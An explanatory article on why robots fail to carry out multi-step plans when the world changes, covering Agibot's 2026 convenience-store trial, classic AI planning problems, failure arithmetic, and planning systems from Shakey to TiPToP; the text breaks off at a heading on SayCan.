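# Why robots and other agents struggle to carry out complex plans when the world changes

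## What carrying out a plan involves and where it breaks

Plan execution is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence that deals with turning a plan into action. A robot, or the people who program it, works out a series of steps that should lead from the current situation to a goal, and the robot then performs them. The steps depend on facts, such as that a cup is on a certain shelf, a door opens when pushed, or the floor is dry. If one of those facts is false when the robot reaches the step that needs it, the step can fail, and so can later steps that build on it. Factory engineers have long limited this problem by fixing parts in known positions and keeping people away. Homes, shops and hospitals are not so orderly, and researchers have worked on the problem since the 1960s without agreeing on a solution.

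On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese robot manufacturer Agibot ran a public trial in which six of its G2 robots worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. The company broadcast the shift live. The G2 has a torso and arms on a wheeled base. According to CHIP's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026), a Polish report, one robot greeted customers, two fetched goods and looked after the shelves, one made coffee, one ran the till and the hot food, and one cleaned tables. IT之家's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”*, a Chinese news report of 4 November, gives the company's verdict on each robot and its own tally of 1,730 completed tasks: 683 customer greetings, 369 items fetched or delivered, 277 rounds of shelf inspection and restocking, 147 coffees, 128 table cleanings and 126 hot-food orders.

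The organisers also invited testers to make trouble for the robots. According to a Chinese-language newspaper report, 世界新聞網's *6機器人便利店打工 煮咖啡、理貨都行 200萬人在線「監工」* (2026), the testers mixed sugared cola with sugar-free and asked for only the sugar-free kind, disordered the chewing-gum shelf, stood in the middle of an aisle and blocked the way with cardboard boxes. The robots identified the right products, put the gum back compartment by compartment, and stopped at each obstruction before driving round it.

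Agibot passed four of the six and failed two. The restocking robot had not kept up with the pace of the shop. The cleaning robot, on night duty, came to a full rubbish bin, left its set route and drove out of the store. NDTV (2026), an Indian broadcaster, also reported that the robot failed to return to its position, but the IT之家 article it credited doesn't mention this, so it is unclear whether the robot came back on its own. None of these reports explains how the full bin led the robot to drive out through the open door.

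The trial is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Greetings made up 39.5% of the completed tasks, as CHIP points out, and the average of about 12 tasks per robot per hour means little unless we know how long the robots actually worked and how difficult each task was. We also can't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. The Russian site iXBT noted in *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине* that Agibot did not say how often human operators had to step in. *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), from the Hungarian science site Qubit, describes the trial mainly as good advertising for the manufacturer.

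### Heating soup

Suppose someone asks a household robot to heat some soup and carry it to the table. The robot is an embodied agent, meaning a system that senses and acts through a body in the physical world or a simulation of it. Its plan is an ordered set of sub-tasks that should take it from the present state to the goal. The sub-tasks might be to open the cupboard, take out a bowl, pour in the soup, put the bowl in the microwave, run the microwave for two minutes, take the bowl out, carry it to the table and set it down. Most of these break down into reaches, grasps and turns of the wrist, so a plan of eight sub-tasks can easily become fifty separate movements.

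Every sub-task has preconditions, facts that must hold for it to have its intended effect. To pour the soup, the robot needs an upright, empty bowl under the carton. To put the bowl in the microwave, it needs an open door, an empty turntable and a firm hold on the bowl. The robot can meet some preconditions through earlier steps, such as opening the microwave door, but others must already be true, such as the microwave having power.

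A plan lists what to do, but something else has to control the robot's movements. In many current robots this is a policy, which is a rule, usually learned, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. For example, a grasping policy takes a camera image of the bowl and the current position of the hand, outputs a small movement, then repeats the process with a new image. A policy may cover a single sub-task or the whole job. If it covers the whole job, the robot may have no written plan.

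Control of this kind is closed loop, meaning that each action depends on observing the result of the last one. A 1969 example from the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes shows the difference. They wrote a man's strategy for getting home from his office as a short program: face south, walk seventeen blocks, turn right, then walk until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street". On the first stretch he counts blocks, so if he miscounts, or if a block has vanished since someone drew the map, he turns at the wrong corner and nothing in the program corrects him. On the second stretch he reads the sign after every block, so an error about the distance does no harm. The soup robot has the same choice at the microwave. It can wait two minutes and assume that the soup is hot, or measure the temperature and decide whether to go on.

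A robot can also use what it observes to check and revise the plan as a whole. Execution monitoring means checking during a task whether the world still matches what the plan assumes, for example that the bowl is still in the hand and that there is still a clear place on the table. Replanning means making a new plan, or repairing the old one, from the state the robot has actually reached. If the only bowl is dirty, the robot might add a washing step or use a mug. Recovery means getting back to useful progress after a failed step or an outside change. Replanning is one way to recover, but a simpler one is often enough, such as closing the hand on the bowl a second time.

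Agibot's shop robots had a system for all of this, according to the company. A shared program, Genie Master, assigned the work, received the result of each action and then chose whether to continue, correct the action or hand the job to another robot, according to 世界新聞網. A robot that stops in front of a cardboard box and steers round it has monitored and recovered. The cleaning robot worked under the same program and still left the shop. Skipping the bin, calling a member of staff or waiting would each have been a tolerable recovery. A feedback loop does not ensure that a robot will respond sensibly when the feedback is bad.

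### Four sources of failure

A robot's sensors may show only part of the state that matters to its plan, a problem researchers call partial observability. The bowl may be behind a cereal packet, or the soup may be boiling at the rim and frozen in the middle. McCarthy and Hayes dealt with a version of this problem through the example of a safe. Dialling the right combination opens the safe, but a person who does not know the combination cannot carry out the instruction "dial the combination". He can only dial what he believes the combination to be, and the safe opens if he is right. Similarly, a robot can only reach for the location it has recorded for the bowl, which may not be where the bowl is.

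Actions can also fail when the robot has every relevant fact right. The bowl may slip as the fingers close, or a finger may press the start button too softly. In the Shanghai shop, a soft cake would slide out of a loose grip and crumble in a tight one, and a packet of sweets hung at a slightly wrong angle could catch on its neighbour. A plan that lists "grasp the bowl" as a step with one certain result omits these outcomes. McCarthy and Hayes allowed for a simple case by describing going somewhere as an attempt that leaves the traveller where he was if something blocks the way. But real failures seldom leave things as they were. A failed grasp may push the bowl to the back of the cupboard or tip it over, so the robot then has a different problem to solve.

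People and animals change things while the robot works. Someone might take the bowl for cereal or put a bag of shopping on the clear part of the table. In these cases the robot's information was correct when it made the plan but went out of date afterwards, so the risk grows with the time between looking and acting. The goal can also change. In the shop, customers cancelled orders that a robot was already fetching. The robot kept working, and Agibot counted that in its favour.

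Finally, a plan can fail because of a condition that nobody listed. The microwave might have a child lock, a guest might have left a metal spoon in the bowl, or someone might have folded the table away. Each is obvious once someone points it out, and the designer could have written a rule for it, but would then have had to think of the next one as well. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the full bin in Shanghai was such a condition or whether the designers foresaw it and gave the robot a rule that worked badly.

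The four problems need different remedies but can produce the same symptom. Suppose a robot reaches for a bowl and its hand closes on nothing. If the bowl was never there, the robot should search for it. If the bowl slipped, the robot should try again with a different grip. If somebody has just taken the bowl, the robot should find another one and leave that person alone. If the bowl is too shallow for the hand to hold, trying again won't help. A robot that only registers "grasp failed" has no good way to choose among these responses.

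### What a plan leaves unsaid

Three classic problems in artificial intelligence concern the knowledge a planner needs to reason about its own actions. Researchers encountered them when trying to write that knowledge down in logic, but the difficulties are not limited to logic.

McCarthy and Hayes came upon the frame problem in 1969 while trying to prove the trivial claim that a man who has a telephone and a directory can look up a number, dial it and get into conversation. Their notation described each action by the situation that results from it. They could prove that after looking up the number the man knows it, but not that he still has the telephone, because strict logic doesn't let you assume that a fact stays the same just because the description of an action leaves it out. They had to add a statement that he still has the telephone, and another that the person he is calling is still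 at home. In general, with *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a planner might need *n* × *m* such statements. A kitchen with 20 actions and 100 facts would need up to 2,000, nearly all of the form "opening the cupboard does not move the table".

The natural repair is a default: assume that everything stays as it is unless something changes it. Making that precise took years. McCarthy proposed having the logic prefer whichever account of events involves the least change. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a case where this goes wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. In the intended account the victim dies. In another, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each account avoids a change that the other contains, so the preference for less change cannot choose between them. Later formalisms avoid the trap by writing one rule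 for each fact:

*A fact holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false.*

With rules like this, researchers generally regard the frame problem in its original, logical sense as solved. McCarthy thought it substantially solved by 1985, though he added that he would not be surprised if it came back. Robots still face a practical version of it, because the rule is safe only when the planner has listed every event that can change the fact. A robot can safely assume that a bowl stays on the table until it moves the bowl if the house is empty, but not at breakfast time, when people may move it too. The robot then has to decide which of its hundred facts to check again after each action, since checking all of them takes too long and checking none means acting on stale information.

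Murray Shanahan's *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus* describes the ramification problem as the frame problem for actions with indirect effects, and finds that the hardest cases are those where several such effects interact at once. If the robot lifts a tray, the bowl on the tray moves too, along with the soup in it and the spoon. A default rule that the bowl stays put unless the robot moves the bowl itself then gives the wrong answer, because the robot moved only the tray. Indirect effects can also come later, without any further action. A pan left on the hob while the robot fetches a bowl will eventually boil over and wet the floor, which will change what happens when the robot drives across it with a full bowl. To foresee this, the planner needs rules about how things affect one another as well as rules about what its own actions do.

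The qualification problem is that no one can list all the preconditions of an action in the real world. In an early example from McCarthy and Hayes, a plan to telephone someone can fail because someone has torn the page out of the directory or inked out the number, the telephone company has printed it wrongly, the system is out of order, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes observed that one can keep adding exceptions indefinitely. Later writers usually repeat McCarthy's 1980 example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. This requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and matched to each other, and however many conditions you write down, someone can think of another.

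Their answer was again a default. The planner concludes that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, and drops the conclusion if it learns that the telephone system is broken. People reason in much the same way, and nobody checks the rowlocks and everything else that could be wrong before stepping into a boat. But the default helps only if the planner learns of the exception. The soup robot no longer has to verify an endless list of conditions beforehand, but it has to recognise trouble when it appears, including kinds that no designer named. A robot that uses a learned policy has to do this too. Nobody has to write preconditions for it, but it may still fail at a locked microwave if its training included nothing similar enough.

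### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even rare failures add up. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then the whole task succeeds with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For fifty steps at 98% each this comes to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Now let the robot notice and repair a share *r* of its failures. A step then ruins the task only if it fails and the repair fails too, so the task succeeds with probability

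(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the agent repairs 90% of failures, the chance of an unrepaired failure drops from 2% to 0.2% per step, and a fifty-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98%, with 90% of failures repaired | 98% | 90% | 82% |
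| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To complete fifty steps 90% of the time with no repairs, a robot would need about 99.8% reliability on each step. A fixed production line can reach that level. In June 2026 Agibot ran G2 robots in a tablet factory in Jiangxi, where they loaded and unloaded quality-testing equipment. By the second day they had performed 23,384 operations with 99.97% success, according to company figures in etnet's *【ＡＩ】智元「精靈G2」到龍旗科技工廠直播「上班」，負責平板產線質檢* (2026). At that rate, fifty operations in a row would all succeed more than 98% of the time. After six days Agibot (2026) claimed 99.99% over 64,828 tasks. These figures come from the manufacturer and cover a few movements repeated thousands of times on one line, so they are weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a kitchen.

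The formula treats the steps as independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. Real failures break this assumption in several ways. On the first afternoon of the factory run, a robot sent a request to the conveyor belt, the belt did not respond in time, and a finished tablet stayed where it was. The robot then put the next tablet on top of it, as programmed. etnet quotes an Agibot project director who attributed the fault to friction between two industrial systems and denied that the robot had erred. Wherever the fault lay, the robot needed a clear space to place the next tablet, and the first failure left that space occupied, so the second step failed too. In the kitchen, a bowl that the robot sets down crooked is harder to pick up again, and the problem gets worse with each step until it is detected.

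Steps can also share a cause of failure. Suppose that steam clouds the robot's camera on one day in ten, and that its steps succeed 84.5% of the time on those days and 99.5% of the time on the rest. The average is still 98%, but because the failures are concentrated on the steamy days, the robot now completes all fifty steps without repairs on about 70% of days, twice the figure from the simple formula. Repairs, however, help less. A second attempt through the same steam will probably fail like the first, and if it does, even perfect repairs on clear days won't raise the completion rate much above 90%. If failures were independent, repairing 99% of them instead of 90% would raise it to 99%.

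Some failures cannot be undone. A robot can retry a missed grasp in a few seconds, but it cannot put spilled soup back in the bowl. A 90% repair rate is much less useful if the remaining 10% includes all the breakages and burns. A robot can also repair only the failures it detects. If it does not notice that the microwave never started, it will serve cold soup and record every step as a success.

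Researchers and engineers hold five main views on how to deal with these difficulties. The first is that a robot should plan with an explicit model of the world and repair the plan when events contradict it, an approach that goes back to Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s. The second is that a general reasoning model, like those behind today's chatbots, should direct the robot. The third is that the robot should learn its skill from large amounts of robot experience, and the fourth is that it should learn to predict the results of its actions before it takes them. The fifth is that people should limit the setting and stay available to help. Four disputed questions test these views: whether present systems grasp physical cause and effect, such as why a bowl slides on a wet tray; which approach recovers best when something goes wrong; how a robot should reorder its sub-tasks when someone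 could get hurt; and how much of the difficulty disappears when the agent works only in software.

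## The view that a robot should plan with an explicit model and repair the plan

Researchers who hold this view want a robot to keep an explicit model, a written description of the current state and of what each action requires and changes. A planning program searches the model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Another program monitors execution and repairs the plan when one of its assumptions fails. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built an early and influential planner of this kind at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970. Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, at MIT, have since extended the approach to robots with uncertain information about where things are.

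Their central argument is that when a plan fails, a robot with an explicit model can find the assumption that was wrong, whereas nobody can do this if the robot has only a learned policy. Suppose the soup robot's hand closes on nothing. If the robot has a model, it can check the few assumptions behind the grasp: the bowl was in the cupboard, the hand was empty and nothing blocked the arm. It can then correct the false one and keep the rest. The microwave door is still open and the table is still clear, so it only has to find a bowl.

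Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso, who wrote a standard textbook on planning, add that the robot needs both a descriptive model, which gives the conditions and results of an action, and an operational model, which gives the ways to perform it. "Open the door" may be one line of a plan, but at the door the robot still has to find out whether the handle turns and whether to push or pull. In their view, a robot has to do much of its reasoning while it acts, so completing the plan is only part of a planner's job.

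### Steps as operators

Fikes and Nilsson's planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), describes each action as an operator with three lists. Two of the soup steps would look like this:

| | Put the bowl in the microwave | Heat the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | bowl in hand; door open; turntable empty | bowl in microwave; hand empty; power on |
| Deletions | bowl in hand; turntable empty | soup cold |
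| Additions | bowl in microwave; hand empty | soup hot |

"Heat the soup" here includes shutting the door, running the microwave and opening the door again. To predict the result of an operator, STRIPS checks that the operator's preconditions hold in its model, then removes the facts the operator deletes and inserts the facts it adds. It leaves every other fact unchanged, so the operator doesn't have to include a statement that heating soup does not move the table.

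STRIPS searches backwards from the goal. If the goal is hot soup, it looks for an operator that adds "soup hot" and finds the heating step. That step requires the bowl to be in the microwave, so this becomes a new goal. The step that adds it requires the bowl to be in the hand. STRIPS continues until it reaches preconditions that already hold.

### How Shakey carried out a plan

Shakey was a wheeled robot with a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes, and a program called PLANEX supervised its plans. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how PLANEX stored a plan in a triangle table, which records where each step gets the facts it needs. For example, a plan might start with a full bowl of cold soup on the counter and have four steps: pick up the bowl, put it in the microwave, heat the soup, and serve it by carrying the bowl to the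 table.

| Needed by | True at the start | Added by "pick up" | Added by "put in" | Added by "heat" | Added by "serve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | bowl on counter; hand empty | | | | |
| Put in | door open; turntable empty | bowl in hand | | | |
| Heat | power on | | bowl in microwave; hand empty | | |
| Serve | door open; table clear | | bowl in microwave; hand empty | | |
| Goal | | | | soup hot | bowl on table |

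PLANEX uses this table to work out a kernel for each step, which is the set of facts that must already hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. A step's kernel contains the facts in its own row and every row below, but only those in columns to the left of the step's own column. The kernel for "heat" contains "bowl in microwave", "hand empty", "door open", "power on" and "table clear". It doesn't include "soup hot" because the heating step will make that true. The kernel for the goal is the bottom row.

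Before each action, PLANEX starts at the goal and works back through the kernels until it finds one whose facts all hold. It carries out the matching step and then searches again from the goal. If the goal kernel holds, it stops. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS for a new plan. When everything goes well, this performs the four steps in order. Otherwise the same rule produces different behaviour:

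| Event | Highest kernel that holds | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The bowl slips and lands upright on the counter | Pick up | Picks it up again |
| Someone puts the bowl in the microwave | Heat | Skips two steps and heats the soup |
| Someone heats the soup as well and leaves the door open | Serve | Carries the bowl to the table |
| Someone puts shopping on the table while the bowl of cold soup is in the microwave | None | Replans |

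In the last case the robot finds the problem before it heats the soup, because "table clear" belongs to the kernel of every step that leads up to serving. The repair can also be short, because PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, and STRIPS only has to reach a state from which the old plan can continue. If the robot moves the shopping, the kernel for "heat" holds again and the robot resumes the original plan.

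Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes a longer scenario in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. The model has the first box in the wrong place, omits another box and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It then finds that the first box is already beside the second, so it skips that push. At the closed door no kernel holds, so STRIPS finds a route for the third box through two other doors. Fikes expected the system to handle this scenario but did not present it as a record of an actual run.

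The 1972 version also replaced names with variables where it could. If a plan needed a box under a window and another box was already there, PLANEX could use that one. In the kitchen, a clean mug could stand in for a missing bowl if the operators required only a clean container.

But PLANEX checked its facts against the stored model, which changed only when an action routine detected something. Shakey detected the closed door by driving up to it. If a bowl slid out of the hand without the grasping routine registering it, "bowl in hand" would stay in the model and PLANEX would go on to the next step. The setting was also undemanding. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described the plans of the period as linear sequences for one robot with one goal in a static environment. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called the robot, its surroundings and its tasks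 quite simple by later standards.

### Preparing for everything, or replanning

Instead of repairing a plan, a robot could start with one that already has a branch for every outcome, an approach called contingent planning. If each of the eight soup sub-tasks can turn out in three ways, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible sequences of outcomes. With fifty movements there are about 7 × 10²³. Many of these sequences lead to the same situation, so a planner can save space by storing one action per situation, but a kitchen described by 100 yes-or-no facts still has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible situations. In *Foresight and Reconsideration in Hierarchical Planning and Execution*, Levihn, Kaelbling and colleagues (2013) consider it hopeless in large domains to compute an action in advance for every history of observations.

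A replanner assumes that each action will have its expected result and considers other results only when they occur. FF-Replan, a program that ignored probabilities and replanned after each unexpected result, won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux later objected that many of the competition problems let planners recover from mistakes. Replanning does badly when a wrong action makes the goal unreachable.

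The soup robot faces such a case if it can carry the bowl over a wet patch or take a longer, dry route. A planner that assumes every step will succeed will choose the short route, because under that assumption both routes get the bowl to the table. Once the soup is on the floor, replanning can only produce a plan to mop up and open another carton. Contingent planning would have accounted for a possible fall when comparing the routes. A reasonable compromise is to plan ahead for the few outcomes that the robot cannot undo, and leave missed grasps and moved bowls to replanning.

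### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let the Remote Agent, a system that planned with an explicit model, control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for part of its flight. Its planner turned mission goals into a timed schedule, its executive carried it out, and its diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to infer which component had failed. Livingstone could then propose a repair, and if that was not enough, the executive could request a new plan.

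Engineers simulated several faults during the test. The Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored false readings from a sensor, and, when a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, switched to a control mode that did not need that thruster. Each response depended on telling a broken part from a misleading signal, as advocates of this view recommend.

On the second day, however, the Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The code lacked a safeguard to stop one process from changing shared information while the other was using it. Ground staff stopped the experiment, found the cause and ran a shorter scenario on 21 May, which completed the test objectives.

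Two years earlier, a NASA group had found the same type of error in another part of the executive, using software that checks the possible orderings of events. Livingstone could not have diagnosed the deadlock, because its model covered the spacecraft hardware but not the program running the plan. The test is good evidence that a model helps with faults in the parts it describes. It is much weaker evidence that a model would help a robot in a kitchen, since engineers had documented every valve and switch on the spacecraft and nobody was there to move them.

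### Planning with uncertain facts

STRIPS treats a fact as true or false. The soup robot often has only a probability, so Kaelbling, Lozano-Pérez and others have it keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the robot updates the belief *b* with this rule:

*b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)*

Here *b(s)* is the old probability of state *s*. *T(s′ | s, a)* is the chance that the world goes from *s* to *s′* during action *a*, and *O(o | s′, a)* is the chance of observation *o* if the new state is *s′*. The sign ∝ means that the robot scales the results so they add up to 1.

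Suppose the robot was 90% sure this morning that the bowl was in the cupboard. Since then there is a 20% chance that someone has taken the bowl out if it was there, and a 10% chance that someone has put it back if it was not. The sum in the formula gives the probability that it is there now, before the robot looks:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

Before the robot opened the cupboard, the chance that the bowl was inside was 73%. The robot looks in and detects no bowl. A cereal packet may be hiding it, so if the bowl is there, the camera has a 30% chance of missing it. If the bowl is elsewhere, the camera has a 95% chance of correctly reporting no bowl. The weights are therefore 0.30 × 0.73 = 0.219 for "in the cupboard" and 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.257 for "elsewhere". Scaling them to add up to 1 gives a 46% chance that the bowl is in the cupboard.

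With a yes-or-no model, the robot would have recorded the bowl as gone and searched the house. With a 46% probability that the bowl is still there, moving the cereal packet is clearly worthwhile. If the robot then gets a view in which it would miss the bowl only 5% of the time, and still sees nothing, the probability falls to about 4%. If it detects a bowl, the probability rises to about 94%.

A robot can easily update the probabilities of two possible states, but ten objects that could each be in any of twenty places give 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, states. Choosing the best action is even harder, because the robot has to consider what it might see at each step and what it would do next in each case. With three available actions and two possible observations at each step, there are over 14 million strategies for four steps and about 600 trillion for five. Exact methods therefore work only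 on small problems.

The planner in the system that Levihn and colleagues build on avoids this problem by treating knowledge as a precondition. Before the robot can pick up an object, it must know the object's position to within a set tolerance, and the planner can include a looking action to meet that condition. The planner makes a partial plan from the current belief, the robot acts and updates the belief, and the system then continues from the furthest step in the plan whose conditions hold. This is close to the PLANEX rule, except that the conditions are on beliefs rather than plain facts.

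### When to reconsider a plan

A plan can still work but no longer be the best one. In an example from Levihn and colleagues, a robot plans a straight path through a room and then sees an obstacle on it. The older version of the system moves the obstacle because the plan is still possible, whereas a new plan would go around it.

They tested three versions in simulated rooms where the robot began without knowing about the movable objects. One version replanned only after a failure, another replanned after every action, and the selective version replanned when it discovered a new object or found a path at least a metre shorter than the current plan. The averages come from 137 runs:

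| | Only on failure | After every action | Selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time, relative to the first column | 1 | 1.33 | 0.81 |
| Pick-ups and placements | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Looks | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Moves | 11.4 | 9.0 | 8.1 |

Selective replanning halved the robot's handling of obstacles, which also saved computing time because the planner had fewer movements to work out. The effect on computing time ranged from a 43% saving in one room to a 6% increase in another. These times exclude the robot's physical movements, and the simulated sensing and movement errors were very small. The system also ran on a real PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. To get through a doorway, the PR2 had to move two chairs that it had no prior information about. The trial shows that the method can run on a real robot, but not how reliable it is.

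If a robot replans selectively, a bag left on the counter would trigger replanning only if it lay on the robot's path or where the robot meant to put something. This keeps computing time down, but a designer has to decide carefully, in advance, which changes should trigger replanning.

### Checking before and after each step

Recent systems use networks that interpret images and language to check the facts in the robot's model. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that checks an action's preconditions before starting and its intended effects afterwards. To check whether a cup is on a table, the system puts five versions of the question to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. If the answers conflict, or if the vision-language model rates the view as inadequate, the robot moves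 to a better position and asks again. If a fact is false, the system corrects its record and replans.

A wheeled robot with one arm attempted four household jobs, such as cutting a lemon and fetching a plate from a cluttered table, 25 times each. Something unexpected happened in 72 of the 100 trials. The system succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which handled surprises without seeking better views, and 69% for COWP. COWP also had no planner for the arm's movements, a disadvantage unrelated to active perception.

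In a simulated test in which the researchers deliberately made half of all grasps and cuts fail, the system completed 66.5% of tasks with both checks, 53.0% with only the check on effects and 41.5% with only the check on preconditions. With so many failures, checking afterwards was bound to be valuable. A weakness of the method is that the answers to five versions of a question about one image are not independent. If steam hides the bowl, the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

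*Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) focuses on problems that are visible before the robot acts. Its opening example is a person who goes to heat a bowl of soup, sees a plate already in the microwave and takes the plate out first. Before each sub-task, the system builds a scene graph, a list of the objects it can see with their states and spatial relations, and compares it with stored graphs of suitable scenes for the same sub-task. If none is similar enough, the system uses a language model to assess whether the difference matters and, if so, to suggest how to change the plan.

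On RoboFail, a set of 100 scenarios that each contain a failure, the system completed about 72% of tasks. A version of an older method that replanned after detecting a failure completed about 68%. On 150 scenarios that Yu and colleagues made themselves, the figures were 79% and 67%. The system was also faster on both sets. But early checking helps only if the check is good. When the vision-language model GPT-4o simply judged images before each sub-task, success on RoboFail fell to 47%, well below the 68% for replanning after failure.

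Every scenario included something that would defeat the original plan, so these rates measure recovery and give little evidence of how often the system would interrupt a plan that was going well. The system also adds a scene to its store as soon as the language model approves it, before the robot has carried out the sub-task, so one mistaken approval could let similar scenes through later without any further check.

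### TiPToP

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest recent evidence for planning itself. The system, developed at MIT by a team that included Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, needs no robot training data. It uses a pair of images from a wrist-mounted camera to estimate the depth of the scene and propose ways to grasp the objects. A vision-language model names the objects and translates the instruction into a formal goal, such as "crackers on tray".

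The planner then looks for a suitable order of actions and for movements the arm can make. In one case, a drinks can blocked every way of grasping a packet of crackers. The planner calculated that plans to grasp the packet directly would fail, so it chose a longer plan that moved the can first.

The researchers compared TiPToP with π₀.₅-DROID, a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its training had included 350 hours of demonstrations on the same type of robot. Each system made 165 attempts over 28 tabletop scenes:

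| Type of task | TiPToP | π₀.₅-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| With distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instructions that need interpretation | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Total | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

TiPToP's advantage over the VLA was smaller when outsiders ran the test. On the developers' own robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and the VLA in 9. On a robot run by a separate team at the University of Pennsylvania, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 attempts and the VLA in 27. The scenes also differed, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to who ran the trials. On MolmoSpaces, a public simulation benchmark, TiPToP averaged 46.1%. The next-best system that wasn't trained on the benchmark's own kind of data averaged 41.3%, and a system that was trained on such data reached 60.1%.

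TiPToP does not yet repair plans, an ability that Fikes had designed for Shakey by 1971. It looks once, then calculates the whole movement and carries it out. In one of the Pennsylvania scenes, where the task was to put red cubes on a plate, it succeeded once in five attempts, while the VLA succeeded every time because it could retry after a slip.

TiPToP's failures are easy to trace because its parts are separate, which supports the argument about diagnosis. In another 173 trials, the researchers traced 31 of the 55 failures to grasping, 13 to wrong estimates of an object's shape, 6 to the vision-language model and 5 to the planner. If a second attempt had rescued every failed grasp, success would have risen from 68% to 86%, though some second attempts would surely have failed too.

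Shen and colleagues call the lack of feedback the system's most important limitation and propose repeating perception and planning after each object. In their timed scenes, this stage took 7 to 21 seconds, which is tolerable when packing a tray but long for a robot holding hot soup. MIT's *Robots That Think Before They Act* describes closed-loop execution as the team's ongoing work.

### Facts that the model leaves out

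Critics of explicit models object that the fact that matters is often missing from the model, which is the practical side of the qualification problem. PLANEX would microwave a bowl with a metal spoon in it, because its kernels include no condition about spoons and every condition it does check would hold until the spoon sparked.

Supporters reply that designers no longer have to supply all the facts by hand. TiPToP can tell peanut butter crackers from other snacks although nobody programmed it to, and Yu and colleagues' system uses a language model to determine what belongs in a microwave. An explicit structure also seems to help these networks. In 30 failure cases recorded with a real robot arm, GPT-4o noticed 57% of the problems from images alone and 77% from scene graphs. When it was also given a list of the objects, the gap shrank, with 80% noticed from images and 83% from scene graphs.

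The reply works best when the model can already represent the missing fact. TiPToP originally had only one relation for stating goals, that one object is on another. This relation can express that a bowl should be on a table, but not that the soup should be hot. To add whiteboard wiping, the researchers wrote two new relations, an operator, and a controller, which took less than a day. The system of Oloo and colleagues has a richer vocabulary, but it checks only the preconditions and effects that someone has listed for each action, so it too would miss the spoon.

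Comparing whole scenes could detect the spoon without a rule about metal, but the method of Yu and colleagues can miss it when the scene contains many objects. The method averages three measures of similarity: how well the objects match, how well their relations match, and how many connections each object has. Suppose a stored scene has ten objects and ten relations, and the present scene differs only by a spoon in the bowl. The first two measures fall to 10/11, or 0.91, and the average stays above 0.9. The threshold in their experiments was 0.85, so the system would proceed without consulting the language model. With only three objects and three relations, the spoon would bring the score below the threshold, and the language model could then judge whether the spoon was dangerous.

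## The view that a general reasoning model should direct the robot

A planner's list of conditions can easily omit the metal spoon in the bowl. But if you show a present-day chatbot a photograph of that bowl and ask whether it can go in the microwave, it will probably warn you about the spoon. The models behind chatbots have learned from huge amounts of text and images that metal sparks in microwaves, that pans on the hob are hot and that the lid comes off before the soup comes out. People who hold this view think a robot can use that knowledge. They say it lacks only an interface that lets the model find out what is around the robot and move its body.

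Qu, Chen and Zhang (2026) defend a strong version of this view in *Robo Harness*. They argue that language models can already break tasks into steps, plan, reason about space and use tools, so engineers should give them a small, complete set of controls instead of training them to output robot movements. Such training needs recordings of robots at work, which are slow to collect and never cover every kitchen a robot might work in.

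### SayCan

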